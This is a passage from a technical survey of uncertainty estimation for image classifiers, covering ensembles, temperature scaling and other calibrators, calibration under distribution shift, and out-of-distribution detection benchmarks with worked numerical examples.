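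Later studies have found that ensembling can improve or worsen calibration. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) reports that a deep ensemble of ResNet-18 networks lowered ECE from 0.034 to 0.007 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.323 to 0.206 under shift. In *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025), a study of predicting phases of the El Niño climate cycle, ensembles had a worse ECE than almost all their members, though they were still well calibrated. Averaging the members' predictions reliably gives a better log-likelihood than the members' average, but it improves calibration only when the members are overconfident enough. If averaging makes the ensemble underconfident, temperature scaling afterwards can correct this.

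### Cheaper versions and embedded hardware

The extra computation and memory an ensemble needs matter most on small computers in cars, drones and cameras. If a car's processor needs 20 milliseconds to run one network on one frame, it can keep up with a camera taking 30 frames a second, which leaves 33 milliseconds per frame. Running five networks one after another would take 100 milliseconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 1.4 metres. A ResNet-50 has about 25.6 million weights, which take up 51 megabytes at 16 bits each, so five such networks need 256 megabytes. Monte Carlo dropout stores only one network but still has to run it several times per frame.

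BatchEnsemble reduces memory by letting the members share most of their weights. Each member scales the shared weights by the outer product of two vectors of its own. For a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs, five separate networks need 1.3 million weights, while five BatchEnsemble members need about 267,000, only 2% more than a single network. But *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* found that the members behaved more like one model than an ensemble. Sharing weights restricts how much members can differ, which can remove the disagreement that an ensemble is meant to measure.

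Last-layer methods average over several final layers but run the rest of the network only once, so they need little more compute than a single network. Seligmann and colleagues found that averaging over the last layer alone was often enough for convolutional networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights. Ensembles whose members started with different last layers were still clearly more accurate and better calibrated under shift than the single-peak methods.

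Distillation moves the extra computation of an ensemble from deployment to training. Engineers train an ensemble, then train one "student" network to reproduce its uncertainty estimates, and deploy only the student. *Efficient Estimation and Exploitation of Predictive Uncertainties in Deep Learning-based Machine Vision* (Landgraf, 2025) applies this method to networks that label every pixel of a scene and estimate its depth. The student's uncertainty estimates were at least as good as the ensemble's, with about a tenth of the computation, and they remained good under distribution shift in the pixel-labelling tests. A student can still reproduce the ensemble's mistakes, including confident errors that all the members share.

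### Pretrained backbones

Most engineers now start from a pretrained network, or backbone, and fine-tune it on their own images. Ensemble members that start from the same backbone may end up too similar. Seligmann and colleagues found that ensembles of text classifiers were no more accurate than single models. They suspect that the members started so close together that they all converged to the same peak of the posterior. Pretraining each member separately would avoid this, but would repeat the most compute-intensive part of training for every member.

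The problem is greater when the backbone stays frozen, as in the satellite-image tests by Lehmann and colleagues, where the ensemble members differed only in their final layers. The team tried a Gaussian process instead, but it was harder to train. The first version gave unstable results for several encoders, so the team had to switch to a simpler form and tune it further.

A single fine-tuned network may be enough for some tasks. Landgraf combined several uncertainty methods with Depth Anything V2, a large pretrained model that estimates distances from one image. Fine-tuning it to predict a spread along with each distance gave reliable uncertainties without reducing accuracy or speed. But that spread mainly reflects noise in the data, so it does not separately measure what the model has not learned.

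## Correcting confidence after or during training

A hospital that lacks the compute to run five networks on every scan can still correct the confidence of a single network. Post-hoc calibrators do this after training by applying a small correction fitted on labelled held-out images. Other methods change the training loss so that the network becomes less confident.

### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number T, the temperature, before the softmax. Engineers choose the T that gives the lowest negative log-likelihood on n held-out images:

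$$p_k(T) = \frac{\exp(z_k/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}, \qquad \hat{T} = \arg\min_{T>0} \; -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_{i,y_i}(T)$$

At temperature T = 1, an image with logits 4, 2 and 0 has class probabilities of 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. Dividing the logits by T = 2 gives 2, 1 and 0, and the probabilities become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Accuracy doesn't change, because dividing by a positive number keeps the logits in the same order. As T grows, all three probabilities approach one third, and as T approaches zero, the highest approaches 1.

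Suppose 100 held-out images all have these logits, and the first class is correct for 67 of them, the second for 24 and the third for 9. The average loss is 0.98 at T = 1, 0.83 at T = 2 and 0.89 at T = 4. The fitted temperature is therefore about 2, where the confidence of 0.67 matches the accuracy.

In *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove that the loss is a convex function of 1/T, so any standard optimiser finds the best temperature quickly. But if the network makes no mistakes on the held-out set, which can easily happen when the set is small, the loss keeps falling as T approaches zero, and the corrected network ends up 100% confident in every prediction. One remedy is to forbid temperatures below 1, but that also rules out correcting underconfident networks, as some recent ones are.

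Guo and colleagues popularized temperature scaling in 2017. It cut the expected calibration error (ECE) of a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100 from 0.165 to 0.013, and of a 152-layer network on ImageNet from 0.055 to 0.019.

### More flexible corrections

Matrix scaling multiplies the logits by a full matrix and adds a constant for each class. With 100 classes it has 10,100 parameters, and it overfitted badly in the same 2017 tests, raising the 110-layer network's ECE to 0.255. It can also change the predicted class, and Mattei and Loureiro prove that temperature scaling is the only linear correction of this kind that never does.

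Isotonic regression assumes only that higher confidence should never mean lower accuracy. It replaces each confidence p with f(p), where f is the non-decreasing step function closest to the outcomes a (1 if right, 0 if wrong):

$$\min_{f \text{ non-decreasing}} \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(f(p_i) - a_i\big)^2$$

Isotonic regression corrects confidence with a non-decreasing step function. Suppose a network is right 60% of the time at confidence 0.7 and 56% of the time at 0.8, with equally many images at each. Because the function can't decrease, the best fit gives both groups 0.58. The steps can take any non-decreasing shape, which helps when a network is overconfident in one range and underconfident in another, but fitting them takes more data than fitting a single temperature. On the 110-layer network, isotonic regression reached an ECE of 0.050. With more than two classes, the original version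 corrects each class separately and can change the predicted class. A later version avoids this.

Ensemble temperature scaling uses only one network, despite its name. It takes a weighted average of three sets of probabilities: those at a fitted temperature, the original ones, and equal probabilities for all classes. With weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and a fitted temperature of 2, the image above would get a confidence of 0.7 × 0.67 + 0.2 × 0.87 + 0.1 × 0.33, or about 0.67.

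When fitted on familiar images, these corrections get no information about a shift, which is why temperature scaling did so little for the cloudy satellite images of Lehmann and colleagues. *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (2026) tested a milder-looking change, in which the broad classes stay the same but the test images show subtypes absent from training. Temperature scaling lowered a ResNet-50's ECE on the unseen subtypes by 18% to 57% across four datasets. On one dataset, ECE fell from 0.217 to 0.178, compared with 0.014 on subtypes the network had seen. A gap between seen and unseen subtypes remained for all five network designs on all four datasets.

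### Training losses that limit confidence

Label smoothing changes the training target so that the loss no longer keeps falling as a network becomes more confident about images it already classifies correctly. With C classes and a strength λ, the target for the correct class drops from 1 to 1 − λ + λ/C, and each other class gets λ/C. For two classes and λ = 0.05, the targets are 0.975 and 0.025, so the loss is lowest at 97.5% confidence in the correct class and rises beyond it.

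Entropy regularisation keeps the original target but subtracts α times the prediction's entropy from the loss, which rewards spread-out probabilities. At the usual α of 0.1, the loss on an image with a clean label in a two-class task is lowest at about 99.995% confidence. This limits confidence much less than label smoothing does, although the entropy term also affects predictions that are still uncertain.

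Focal loss multiplies the ordinary loss by a factor that shrinks as the probability p of the correct class rises:

$$\text{focal loss} = -(1-p)^{\gamma} \log p$$

With γ = 3, the factor is 0.125 at p = 0.5 but only 0.001 at p = 0.9. The loss still falls all the way to p = 1, but so slowly that images the network already gets right have little further effect on training.

These losses often, but not always, improve calibration on familiar images. In *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 and measured an ECE of 0.092 with the ordinary loss, 0.040 with label smoothing and 0.018 with focal loss. Focal loss lowered accuracy by about one point. On CIFAR-10, label smoothing made ECE slightly worse. They also found that calibration was best early in training, at epoch 60 of 200 in one run, and that later epochs raised accuracy slightly but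 confidence a lot. Their own method therefore freezes a copy of the early network and penalises the final network for departing from that copy's predictions.

Temperature scaling removes much of the calibration difference between training losses. In *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025), a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 had an ECE of 0.042 with the ordinary loss and 0.013 with a version of focal loss. Temperature scaling reduced these to 0.011 and 0.010.

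Results are less consistent under distribution shift. In *Calibration in One Go*, Kalampalikis, Olmos and Valera (2026) compared several corrections on corrupted photographs using the Brier score, where lower is better. On corrupted CIFAR-100, label smoothing (0.71) beat temperature scaling (0.81) and no correction (0.92). On corrupted CIFAR-10, temperature scaling (0.41) and label smoothing (0.42) were about equal. Their own method trains the network's last layer more slowly than the rest, which removes the need for a separate calibration step. It raised accuracy on clean CIFAR-100 from 65.0% to 70.5%, but its accuracy on the corrupted versions was slightly below the ordinary network's. On corrupted CIFAR-10, its Brier score (0.50) was worse than with no correction (0.45).

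### Corrections designed for shift

The most direct way to prepare a calibrator for distribution shift is to fit it on images altered to simulate it. *Post-hoc Uncertainty Calibration for Domain Drift Scenarios* (2020) perturbs the held-out images by random amounts and fits any of the usual calibrators on them. This lowered ECE on average across shifted test sets. But Kim and Kwon (2024), in *Uncertainty Calibration with Energy Based Instance-wise Scaling in the Wild Dataset*, note that this method left networks worse calibrated on unshifted images than no correction did. A temperature that suits moderately perturbed images is too high for clean ones.

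A calibrator can avoid this compromise if it sets a separate temperature for each image. Tomani, Waseda and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond In-Domain Scenarios*, proposed density-aware calibration, which raises the temperature for images unlike the training set:

1. Run the new image through the network and record its features at several layers.
2. At each layer l, measure the distance s_l from these features to their k-th nearest neighbour among the training images (k was 50 for CIFAR-10).
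3. Compute the temperature as a weighted sum of the distances, $T(x) = w_0 + \sum_l w_l s_l$, and divide the logits by it.

The weights w_l must be positive so that a greater distance never raises confidence. Engineers fit them only on familiar held-out images. With one layer and weights w₀ = 0.4 and w₁ = 2, an image at distance 0.3 gets a temperature of 1 and one at distance 0.8 gets a temperature of 2. If both have logits of 4, 2 and 0, the first image keeps its confidence of 0.87 and the second image's confidence drops to 0.67.

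Tomani and colleagues averaged ECE over clean images and five severities of corruption. Adding the distances to temperature scaling lowered ECE from 0.045 to 0.035 for a ResNet-152 on ImageNet and from 0.115 to 0.065 for a VGG16 on CIFAR-100, but made no difference for a DenseNet-121 on CIFAR-100. A Vision Transformer had an ECE of 0.038 with no correction, 0.042 with temperature scaling and 0.038 with the distances added, so the distances only reversed the increase from temperature scaling.

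Kim and Kwon set the temperature from the logits instead, using a quantity called the energy:

$$F(x) = -\log \sum_{k} \exp(z_k)$$

The energy preserves the overall level of the logits, which the softmax discards. Logits of 4, 2 and 0 give the same probabilities as logits of 14, 12 and 10, but the energies are −4.1 and −14.1. Networks tend to produce lower energies for images they classify correctly. Kim and Kwon fit one bell curve to the energies of correct held-out predictions and another to those of incorrect ones. For each new image, they start from the ordinary fitted temperature, then lower it if the image's energy is typical of correct predictions and raise it if the energy is typical of errors.

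The evaluation also includes a few images unrelated to the task, such as close-ups of textures or photographs of house numbers, and counts every prediction on them as an error. The table gives expected calibration error (ECE) with and without these images, averaged over clean images and five severities of corruption.

| Network and dataset | No correction | Temperature scaling | Energy, no unrelated images | Energy, with unrelated images |
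|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-201, CIFAR-10 | 0.129 | 0.093 | 0.054 | 0.045 |
| DenseNet-201, CIFAR-100 | 0.228 | 0.112 | 0.069 | 0.059 |
| DenseNet-201, ImageNet | 0.070 | 0.055 | 0.055 | 0.049 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 0.073 | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0.053 |

On the small CIFAR photographs, most of the improvement came from the energy. On ImageNet, all of the gain over temperature scaling came from the unrelated images. Temperature scaling was fitted without unrelated images in this comparison, so the table doesn't show how well it would do with them.

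*Quantile Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration* (2026) sets each image's temperature from the rank of its confidence instead of the confidence itself, because ranks stay the same when a shift inflates all the logits together. This reasoning depends on the shift roughly preserving the order of the confidences. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) applies density-aware calibration to 3D object detection.

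### A comparison on eight natural shifts

Roschewitz and colleagues compared these methods on eight tasks with natural shifts, whereas most earlier tests used synthetic corruptions. In one task, networks learn to grade breast density on images from one mammography machine and are tested on images from others. In another, they learn to grade diabetic eye disease on American photographs and are tested on French and Indian ones. The rest cover chest X-rays, stained tissue, wildlife camera images, drawings, and two datasets with unfamiliar subtypes of familiar classes.

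The team trained 420 models. Some used one of six designs and started from random weights, while others started from foundation models, large networks already trained on broad collections of images. The team used five training losses: the ordinary loss, label smoothing, entropy regularisation, focal loss, and label smoothing combined with entropy regularisation. They then applied ten post-hoc calibrators. For a fair comparison, they gave the standard calibrators the same unrelated texture images that Kim and Kwon's method uses. A texture image has no correct class, so they labelled each one with equal probabilities for all classes, mixed these images with the ordinary held-out images, and fitted the calibrator as usual.

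For networks trained from scratch, calibrators that used texture images had the lowest calibration errors under shift on all eight tasks, regardless of the training loss. Among these calibrators, the type made no statistically significant difference. Plain temperature scaling with textures was at least as good as the energy method and the most consistent across tasks. Adding density-aware calibration helped a lot on mammograms, made some calibrators worse on stained tissue, and made little difference on several other tasks.

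Without post-hoc correction, the combined loss was usually the best under shift. On the two subtype tasks, it halved ECE compared with the ordinary loss, and neither of its components did as well alone. Its uncorrected probabilities were statistically indistinguishable from those of the calibrators with textures. After post-hoc calibration, though, no special loss consistently beat the ordinary one. Changing the loss may therefore help a lot when an engineer can't fit a calibrator, but there is little reason to do it otherwise.

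On five of the eight tasks, however, the settings with the lowest ECE under shift tended to have a higher ECE on familiar images, sometimes substantially higher.

### Why pictures of textures help

Surprisingly, photographs of textures such as fabric and brick improved a network's confidence estimates on mammograms, even though they were no closer to images from the new mammography machines than to images from the old one. Roschewitz and colleagues measured how close the textures were to each task's images in the network's feature space, and found that they helped whether they were near or far. Kim and Kwon got almost the same expected calibration error (ECE) on CIFAR-10 with images of house numbers (0.0447) as with textures (0.0451).

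Adding images with equal target probabilities can affect temperature scaling only by lowering confidence on every image, familiar or not. The method has a single adjustable number, the temperature T, which it applies to all images. The best T for an image with equal target probabilities is infinite, so adding such images raises T. Mattei and Loureiro prove that a higher T always spreads out a prediction's probabilities.

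Suppose a network gives logits of 4, 2 and 0 to each of 100 held-out images and is perfectly calibrated on them, with 87% confidence and 87% accuracy. Adding ten texture images that happen to get the same logits raises the best temperature from 1 to about 1.25 and lowers confidence on all the images to 81%. The network is now 6 points underconfident on familiar images. If a new scanner lowers its accuracy to 75%, it is 6 points overconfident, compared with 12 at the original temperature. The new temperature improves calibration when accuracy falls below about 84% and worsens it otherwise.

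The textures thus improve calibration if accuracy drops under shift, but worsen it if accuracy holds, which matches the trade-off that Roschewitz and colleagues measured. They found that the best number of texture images varied between tasks, and settled on 10% of the size of the held-out set because it gave a good balance between familiar and shifted data on most tasks. That choice drew on results from shifted images, which an engineer preparing for an unknown shift doesn't have. Adding any number of textures would worsen calibration for a network that stays underconfident under shift.

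Calibrators that treat images differently could in principle learn more from the textures. The energy method can lower confidence just for images whose energy looks wrong, and isotonic regression can lower it mainly at the confidence levels that textures tend to get. Kim and Kwon's CIFAR results without unrelated images suggest that energy carries some information about errors. But on the natural shifts, these methods did not do significantly better than a single higher temperature, so most of the measured gain probably requires no knowledge of the shift.

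Raising the temperature has limited practical benefit. In a two-class task, it doesn't change the order of the confidences, so a clinic that sends its 10% least confident scans to a radiologist will send the same scans as before. A clinic that defers every scan below a fixed confidence will defer more of them, including more that the network classified correctly. If a clinic can get labels for even a few hundred images from the new scanner, it can fit the temperature on those instead of guessing how large the drop in accuracy will be.

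### Calibrating ensembles and pretrained models

The advice changes when engineers average the predictions of several networks. Roschewitz and colleagues built ensembles of three models drawn at random from their pool, and applied temperature scaling either to each member before averaging or to the average. Scaling the members first consistently gave a lower ECE on shifted images, while scaling the average gave a lower ECE on familiar images in five of the eight tasks.

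This is probably because averaging calibrated members makes the ensemble underconfident, which can offset the overconfidence that a shift brings. Fitting a temperature to the average removes that underconfidence. The same reasoning would explain why texture images, so useful for single networks, often made ensembles' calibration worse. The textures lower the members' confidence and averaging lowers it again relative to accuracy, so the ensemble can become too underconfident. On retina photographs, mammograms and stained tissue, adding textures raised the ensembles' ECE even under shift, and raised it more on familiar images.

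Starting from a foundation model improved calibration on both familiar and shifted images, regardless of which calibrator was applied afterward. Model size was not the cause, since larger networks trained from scratch tended to be worse calibrated, and a Vision Transformer initialized with pretrained weights was better calibrated than one of the same size initialized with random weights. Texture images still helped individual fine-tuned models. The lowest errors overall came from fine-tuning several foundation models, fitting an ordinary temperature to each on familiar images, and averaging their probabilities.

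## Uncertainty from a single forward pass and detection of unfamiliar inputs

A car or drone that has time to run its network only once per camera frame needs an uncertainty estimate from that single forward pass. The simplest option is the softmax confidence, but it can rise as an input moves away from the training data.

### Why confidence can rise far from the training data

Most convolutional networks use ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero and leave positive ones unchanged. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions and computes a linear function within each. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved what follows from this:

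1. Take almost any input x and multiply all its values by a growing factor α. Because the regions are finite in number and convex, αx eventually enters one region and stays there.
2. In that region the logits are αVx + a, for a fixed matrix V and vector a, so the gaps between them grow in proportion to α.
3. The softmax depends only on those gaps, so the confidence approaches 100%.

With two classes, a gap of 1 between the logits gives 73% confidence, and a gap of 10 gives 99.995%. Temperature scaling only delays the rise in confidence. If it halves every gap, α has to be twice as large to reach the same confidence.

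Pixel values have a maximum, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to images, but Hein and colleagues found the same behaviour in practice. They scaled up random noise until a network trained on CIFAR-10 was 99.9% confident, which typically took a factor of 8. After they moved the values back into the valid range for pixels, the network was still more than 95% confident on 99.9% of the noise images. The problem was milder on photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of the network's classes. Its average confidence on them was 80%, compared with 95% on CIFAR-10 test images.

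### Scores from the logits

*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) used softmax confidence to detect misclassified and out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. This method remains the standard baseline for both tasks.

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed using the energy F(x) instead, the same quantity that Kim and Kwon later used to set temperatures. The two scores are closely related:

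$$\log(\text{confidence}) = F(x) + \max_k z_k$$

Adding the largest logit to the energy gives the log of the softmax confidence, but it removes the overall level of the logits, which is often higher for familiar images. In one example, a CIFAR-10 photograph and an image of a house number had softmax confidences of 1.0 and 0.99, but energies of −11.2 and −7.1.

Detection studies often report the percentage of OOD images that are wrongly accepted when the threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar images. Averaged over six sets of OOD images, this miss rate was 51% for softmax and 33% for energy. AUROC, here the chance that a random OOD image is scored as less familiar than a random familiar one, rose only from 0.909 with softmax to 0.919 with energy. On textures, it fell from 0.885 to 0.852.

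Energy also has a theoretical weakness, because the training loss depends only on the probabilities and so does not determine the energy of any image. The score therefore relies on how trained networks tend to behave.

### Distances between features

Other scores compare a new image's features f(x) with those of the training images. The Mahalanobis score, from *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018), uses the mean feature vector μ_c of each class and one covariance matrix Σ shared by all classes:

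$$M(x) = \min_c \; (f(x)-\mu_c)^\top \, \Sigma^{-1} \, (f(x)-\mu_c)$$

The covariance matrix scales distance along each feature relative to that feature's usual spread. If one feature has a standard deviation of 1 and another of 10, moving 5 units adds 25 to the score along the first and 0.25 along the second. A later variant, the relative Mahalanobis score, subtracts the distance to the training set as a whole, which removes variation unrelated to class.

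The Mahalanobis score can miss out-of-distribution images with short feature vectors. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) fixes this by dividing each vector by its length before computing any means or distances, which also makes the features better fit the Gaussian distributions that the score assumes.

The nearest-neighbour score in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) makes no assumption about how each class's features are distributed. It scales every feature vector to length 1 and measures the distance from the new image to its k-th closest training image. A drawback is the memory needed to store the training features. A ResNet-50 produces 2,048 features per image, which adds up to about 10 gigabytes for all of ImageNet's training images.

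Distance scores can work only if the network keeps the features of unfamiliar images apart from those of familiar ones. Learning to separate dogs from wolves does not require a network to preserve whatever distinguishes a tractor from both, so a tractor's features may fall among those of dogs.

### Networks that preserve distance

To prevent this, *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020) introduced the spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP), which makes one change to the network's hidden layers and one to its output layer.

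The hidden layers of a residual network each add a correction g(x) to their input. Spectral normalization limits the largest factor by which each weight matrix can stretch a vector. If this keeps g from stretching any distance by more than a factor c below 1, the layer's output h(x) = x + g(x) satisfies

$$(1-c)\,\|x-x'\| \;\le\; \|h(x)-h(x')\| \;\le\; (1+c)\,\|x-x'\|$$

so two different inputs cannot end up at the same point. The guarantee weakens with depth. With c = 0.5, ten such layers could still shrink a distance about a thousandfold.

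The output layer becomes an approximate Gaussian process, which gives each logit a variance as well as a mean. *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification* (2025) sets out the calculation. Fixed random weights W and b turn the features into φ(x) = cos(Wf(x) + b), and a matrix Ψ collects these vectors for the training images. The variance is

$$\sigma^2(x) = \phi(x)^\top (\Psi^\top \Psi + I)^{-1} \phi(x)$$

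Suppose φ(x) has length 1 and every training image has a φ that is either identical or orthogonal to it. If n training images share φ(x), the variance σ² is 1/(1 + n), which is 1 when n is 0 and 0.1 when n is 9. SNGP then divides the logits by √(1 + λσ²), where λ is a constant. If λσ² is 3, this has the same effect as a temperature of 2.

Deep deterministic uncertainty keeps the distance-preserving layers and the ordinary softmax. After training, engineers fit one Gaussian to each class's features and compute the density of a new image, with π_c for the share of training images in class c:

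$$q(x) = \sum_c \pi_c \, \mathcal{N}\big(f(x);\, \mu_c, \Sigma_c\big)$$

A low density indicates epistemic uncertainty. If the density is high but the softmax probabilities are spread out, the image is probably ambiguous.

*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a review, rates SNGP as equal to a deep ensemble in calibration and OOD detection, with little more computation than one pass, but notes that it misses the uncertainty between different solutions that fit the training data equally well. Distance-aware networks such as SNGP may also lower their confidence on shifted images they could have classified, because the distance between images does not always match the difference in their meaning. Fog, for example, can move a picture of a dog further than a change of species would.

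### Evidential networks

An evidential network predicts an amount of evidence e_k ≥ 0 for each of K classes. These amounts define a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over possible sets of class probabilities:

$$\alpha_k = e_k + 1, \qquad S = \sum_k \alpha_k, \qquad p_k = \frac{\alpha_k}{S}, \qquad u = \frac{K}{S}$$

The vacuity u measures lack of evidence. With three classes, evidence of 27, 0 and 0 gives the first class a probability of 93%, with a vacuity of 0.1. Evidence of 9 for each class gives each a probability of 33%, also with a vacuity of 0.1, which might suit an ambiguous image of a familiar kind. No evidence for any class also gives each 33%, but with a vacuity of 1. In principle, a single forward pass can therefore distinguish an ambiguous input from an unfamiliar one.

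The main objection is that the training labels do not determine how much evidence the network should output. Each training image has one label, and a common loss averages the log loss over the Dirichlet distribution. Suppose half the blurred digits of some kind are labeled 1 and half are labeled 7. The average loss is 1.00 with no evidence, 0.72 with evidence of 9 for each class, and approaches 0.69 as the evidence grows without limit. These values are the same whether the training set has ten such digits or a million. Engineers therefore add a penalty on evidence, but the amount of evidence then depends on the strength of the penalty instead of how much the network has learned. OOD images have no training labels, so the evidence for them is an extrapolation.

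One reply is that detection only requires ranking images, and evidence may still tend to be lower on unfamiliar images even if its scale is arbitrary. Another is to tie evidence to the data, as PostNet does by multiplying the number of training images in a class by the density of the new image's features under that class. A third is to train on outliers with a target of zero evidence, though the network then has to generalize from those outliers to others.

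Results so far support the critics. In the ImageNet comparison by Hofman and colleagues, PostNet and a standard evidential network did consistently worse than an ordinary single network at selective prediction, and were among the worst methods at detecting OOD inputs. The comparison used only one network design, so it does not rule out better versions of these methods.

Evidence is more reliable where engineers set it by design. *Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities* (Moayedikia, 2026) gives each type of input its own evidential output, and a missing input automatically contributes zero evidence. The system's formal guarantee comes from a separate calibration step.

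### Unknown classes, shifted images and wrong answers

An unfamiliarity score can serve three purposes, and they call for different decisions on the same pictures. Take a classifier that knows dogs, wolves and foxes:

| Image and answer | Unknown class | Shifted image of a known class | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear dog, "wolf" | No | No | Yes |
| Foggy dog, "dog" | No | Yes | No |
| Foggy dog, "wolf" | No | Yes | Yes |
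| Tractor, "dog" | Yes | No | Yes |

A detector that identifies foggy images perfectly can still be poor at identifying a classifier's errors. Suppose the classifier labels 90% of 800 clear images correctly and 70% of 200 foggy ones. Rejecting all the foggy images avoids 60 errors, but it also discards 140 correct answers and leaves 80 errors among the clear images. A perfect error detector would reject only the 140 misclassified images.

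Rejecting shifted images can still be right when nobody has tested the model on them. In *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis*, Hong, Yue and colleagues (2024) count a child's chest X-ray as out-of-distribution for a model trained on adults, although the diseases may be the same. A hospital might reasonably refuse such images even if the model later proved accurate on them.

### OpenOOD and its full-spectrum setting

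Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) compared about 40 methods for detecting unknown classes in *OpenOOD v1.5*. They kept separate out-of-distribution (OOD) images for tuning, because earlier researchers had sometimes tuned detectors on the test images. They also split the test sets into near-OOD sets, which are hard to tell from the training images, and easier far-OOD sets. The table gives AUROC for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. ASH removes the smaller activations in a late layer before computing the logits.

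| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.852 |
| Energy | 0.876 | 0.912 | 0.759 | 0.895 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.842 | 0.897 | 0.554 | 0.743 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.898 | 0.922 | 0.770 | 0.864 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.906 | 0.930 | 0.711 | 0.902 |
| ASH | 0.753 | 0.785 | 0.782 | 0.957 |

No method was best in every test. ASH was the best of these six on ImageNet and the worst on CIFAR-10, and it lost much of its advantage when the team replaced the ResNet-50 with a transformer. Methods that use one forward pass also differed in running time. Softmax added almost nothing, while nearest neighbour and ASH were among the methods that could add far more.

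Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022) argued in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* that a detector should accept shifted images of known classes while rejecting unknown ones. Zhang and colleagues tested this by adding ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R and 10,000 images from ImageNet-C to the images a detector should accept. Softmax's near-OOD AUROC fell from 0.760 to 0.608, and most other methods also lost more than 0.10. The detectors were responding to changes in appearance as well as to new classes.

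That result seems less serious for safety than for detection, because the full-spectrum score penalizes a detector for rejecting any shifted image, even one the classifier got wrong. The classifier's accuracy fell from 76% to 54% when the shifted images were added, which implies that it got only about 35% of them right.

### Whether specialised scores find errors better than softmax

FD-Shifts, the benchmark in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, counts a rejection as correct if the classifier's answer was wrong. It compares scores from research on OOD detection, selective prediction, error detection and uncertainty estimation, which papers had usually tested separately. The tests used a convolutional network and a Vision Transformer trained on six datasets, and covered familiar images, corrupted images, unseen subtypes of known classes, images from new hospitals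 and camera locations, and unknown classes.

The table shows the area under the risk curve for the Vision Transformer trained on CIFAR-100, where lower is better. The results for unknown classes exclude familiar images that the network got wrong.

| Test images | Softmax confidence | Largest logit | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.014 | 0.024 | 0.021 |
| Corrupted | 0.069 | 0.079 | 0.083 |
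| Unseen subtypes | 0.070 | 0.086 | 0.158 |
| Unknown: CIFAR-10 classes | 0.238 | 0.226 | 0.219 |
| Unknown: house numbers | 0.456 | 0.452 | 0.470 |

Softmax, with or without Monte Carlo dropout, was the best or nearly the best score on familiar images and on every shift that kept the known classes. The specialised OOD scores were ahead only on some unknown classes. This is probably because many errors on known classes occur when two labels have similar logits. Softmax confidence falls when the top logits are close, whereas a distance score may still place the image well within the training data.

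Some published comparisons may have understated how well softmax confidence performs because of rounding. A Vision Transformer's logits can be so far apart that the confidence is rounded to exactly 1 for many images, which can then no longer be ranked. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC for separating right from wrong answers was 0.949 with 64-bit numbers, 0.859 with 32-bit and 0.693 with 16-bit, although accuracy was the same.

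Hofman and colleagues later found the same split on ImageNet between finding errors and detecting unknown classes. An engineer who wants fewer wrong answers on a new camera should therefore start with softmax and add a separate OOD score if unknown objects are a real possibility.

### Why success on one kind of unfamiliar image may not carry over

Any set of outliers used for tuning or training covers only a small part of the possible unfamiliar inputs. Hein and colleagues trained networks to give low confidence on noise and on the worst-case images near it. For a CIFAR-10 network, average confidence fell from 83% to 10% on noise and from 80% to 26% on images of house numbers. On CIFAR-100 photographs, which look much more like the training images, confidence stayed at 76%.

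Training on real outliers has the same limitation. In OpenOOD, a method that trains the model to give low confidence on outlier photographs had the best near-OOD AUROC on CIFAR-100 (0.883) because its outliers resembled one of the test sets. Its far-OOD AUROC was 0.814, lower than those of nearest neighbour and relative Mahalanobis, which used no outliers.

A detector can also score well on a test set without recognizing new classes if the OOD images come from a different source and differ in photographic style. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) separates changes in class from changes in appearance by sorting images from a larger version of ImageNet into 64 groups, one for each combination of eight levels of class change and eight levels of appearance change. *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models*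 (2025) instead gives the known and unknown classes matching changes in appearance.

*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek et al., 2026) takes its OOD images from ImageNet's validation set. The candidates were 2,597 images that an earlier relabelling project had not assigned to any of the 1,000 classes. Annotators kept an image only if they agreed on a specific class outside the list, such as a Denison barb, a fish that ImageNet had labelled an electric ray. This left 655 images, which come from the same source as the familiar ones and which people had previously mislabelled.

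The team tested 21 detectors on each of eight networks. For EVA-02, the most accurate network, the best detector's miss rate was 1.2% on a set of plant photographs, 17% on NINCO (a hand-checked set in OpenOOD's near group) and 65% on the new images. Seven detectors came first on at least one of the 15 test sets. These miss rates are optimistic because the team picked each winner after seeing the results. Length-normalized Mahalanobis scores did best on the new images for six of the eight networks, a much better result than the original Mahalanobis score had in OpenOOD. Still, no combination of network and detector missed fewer than 64% of the new images.

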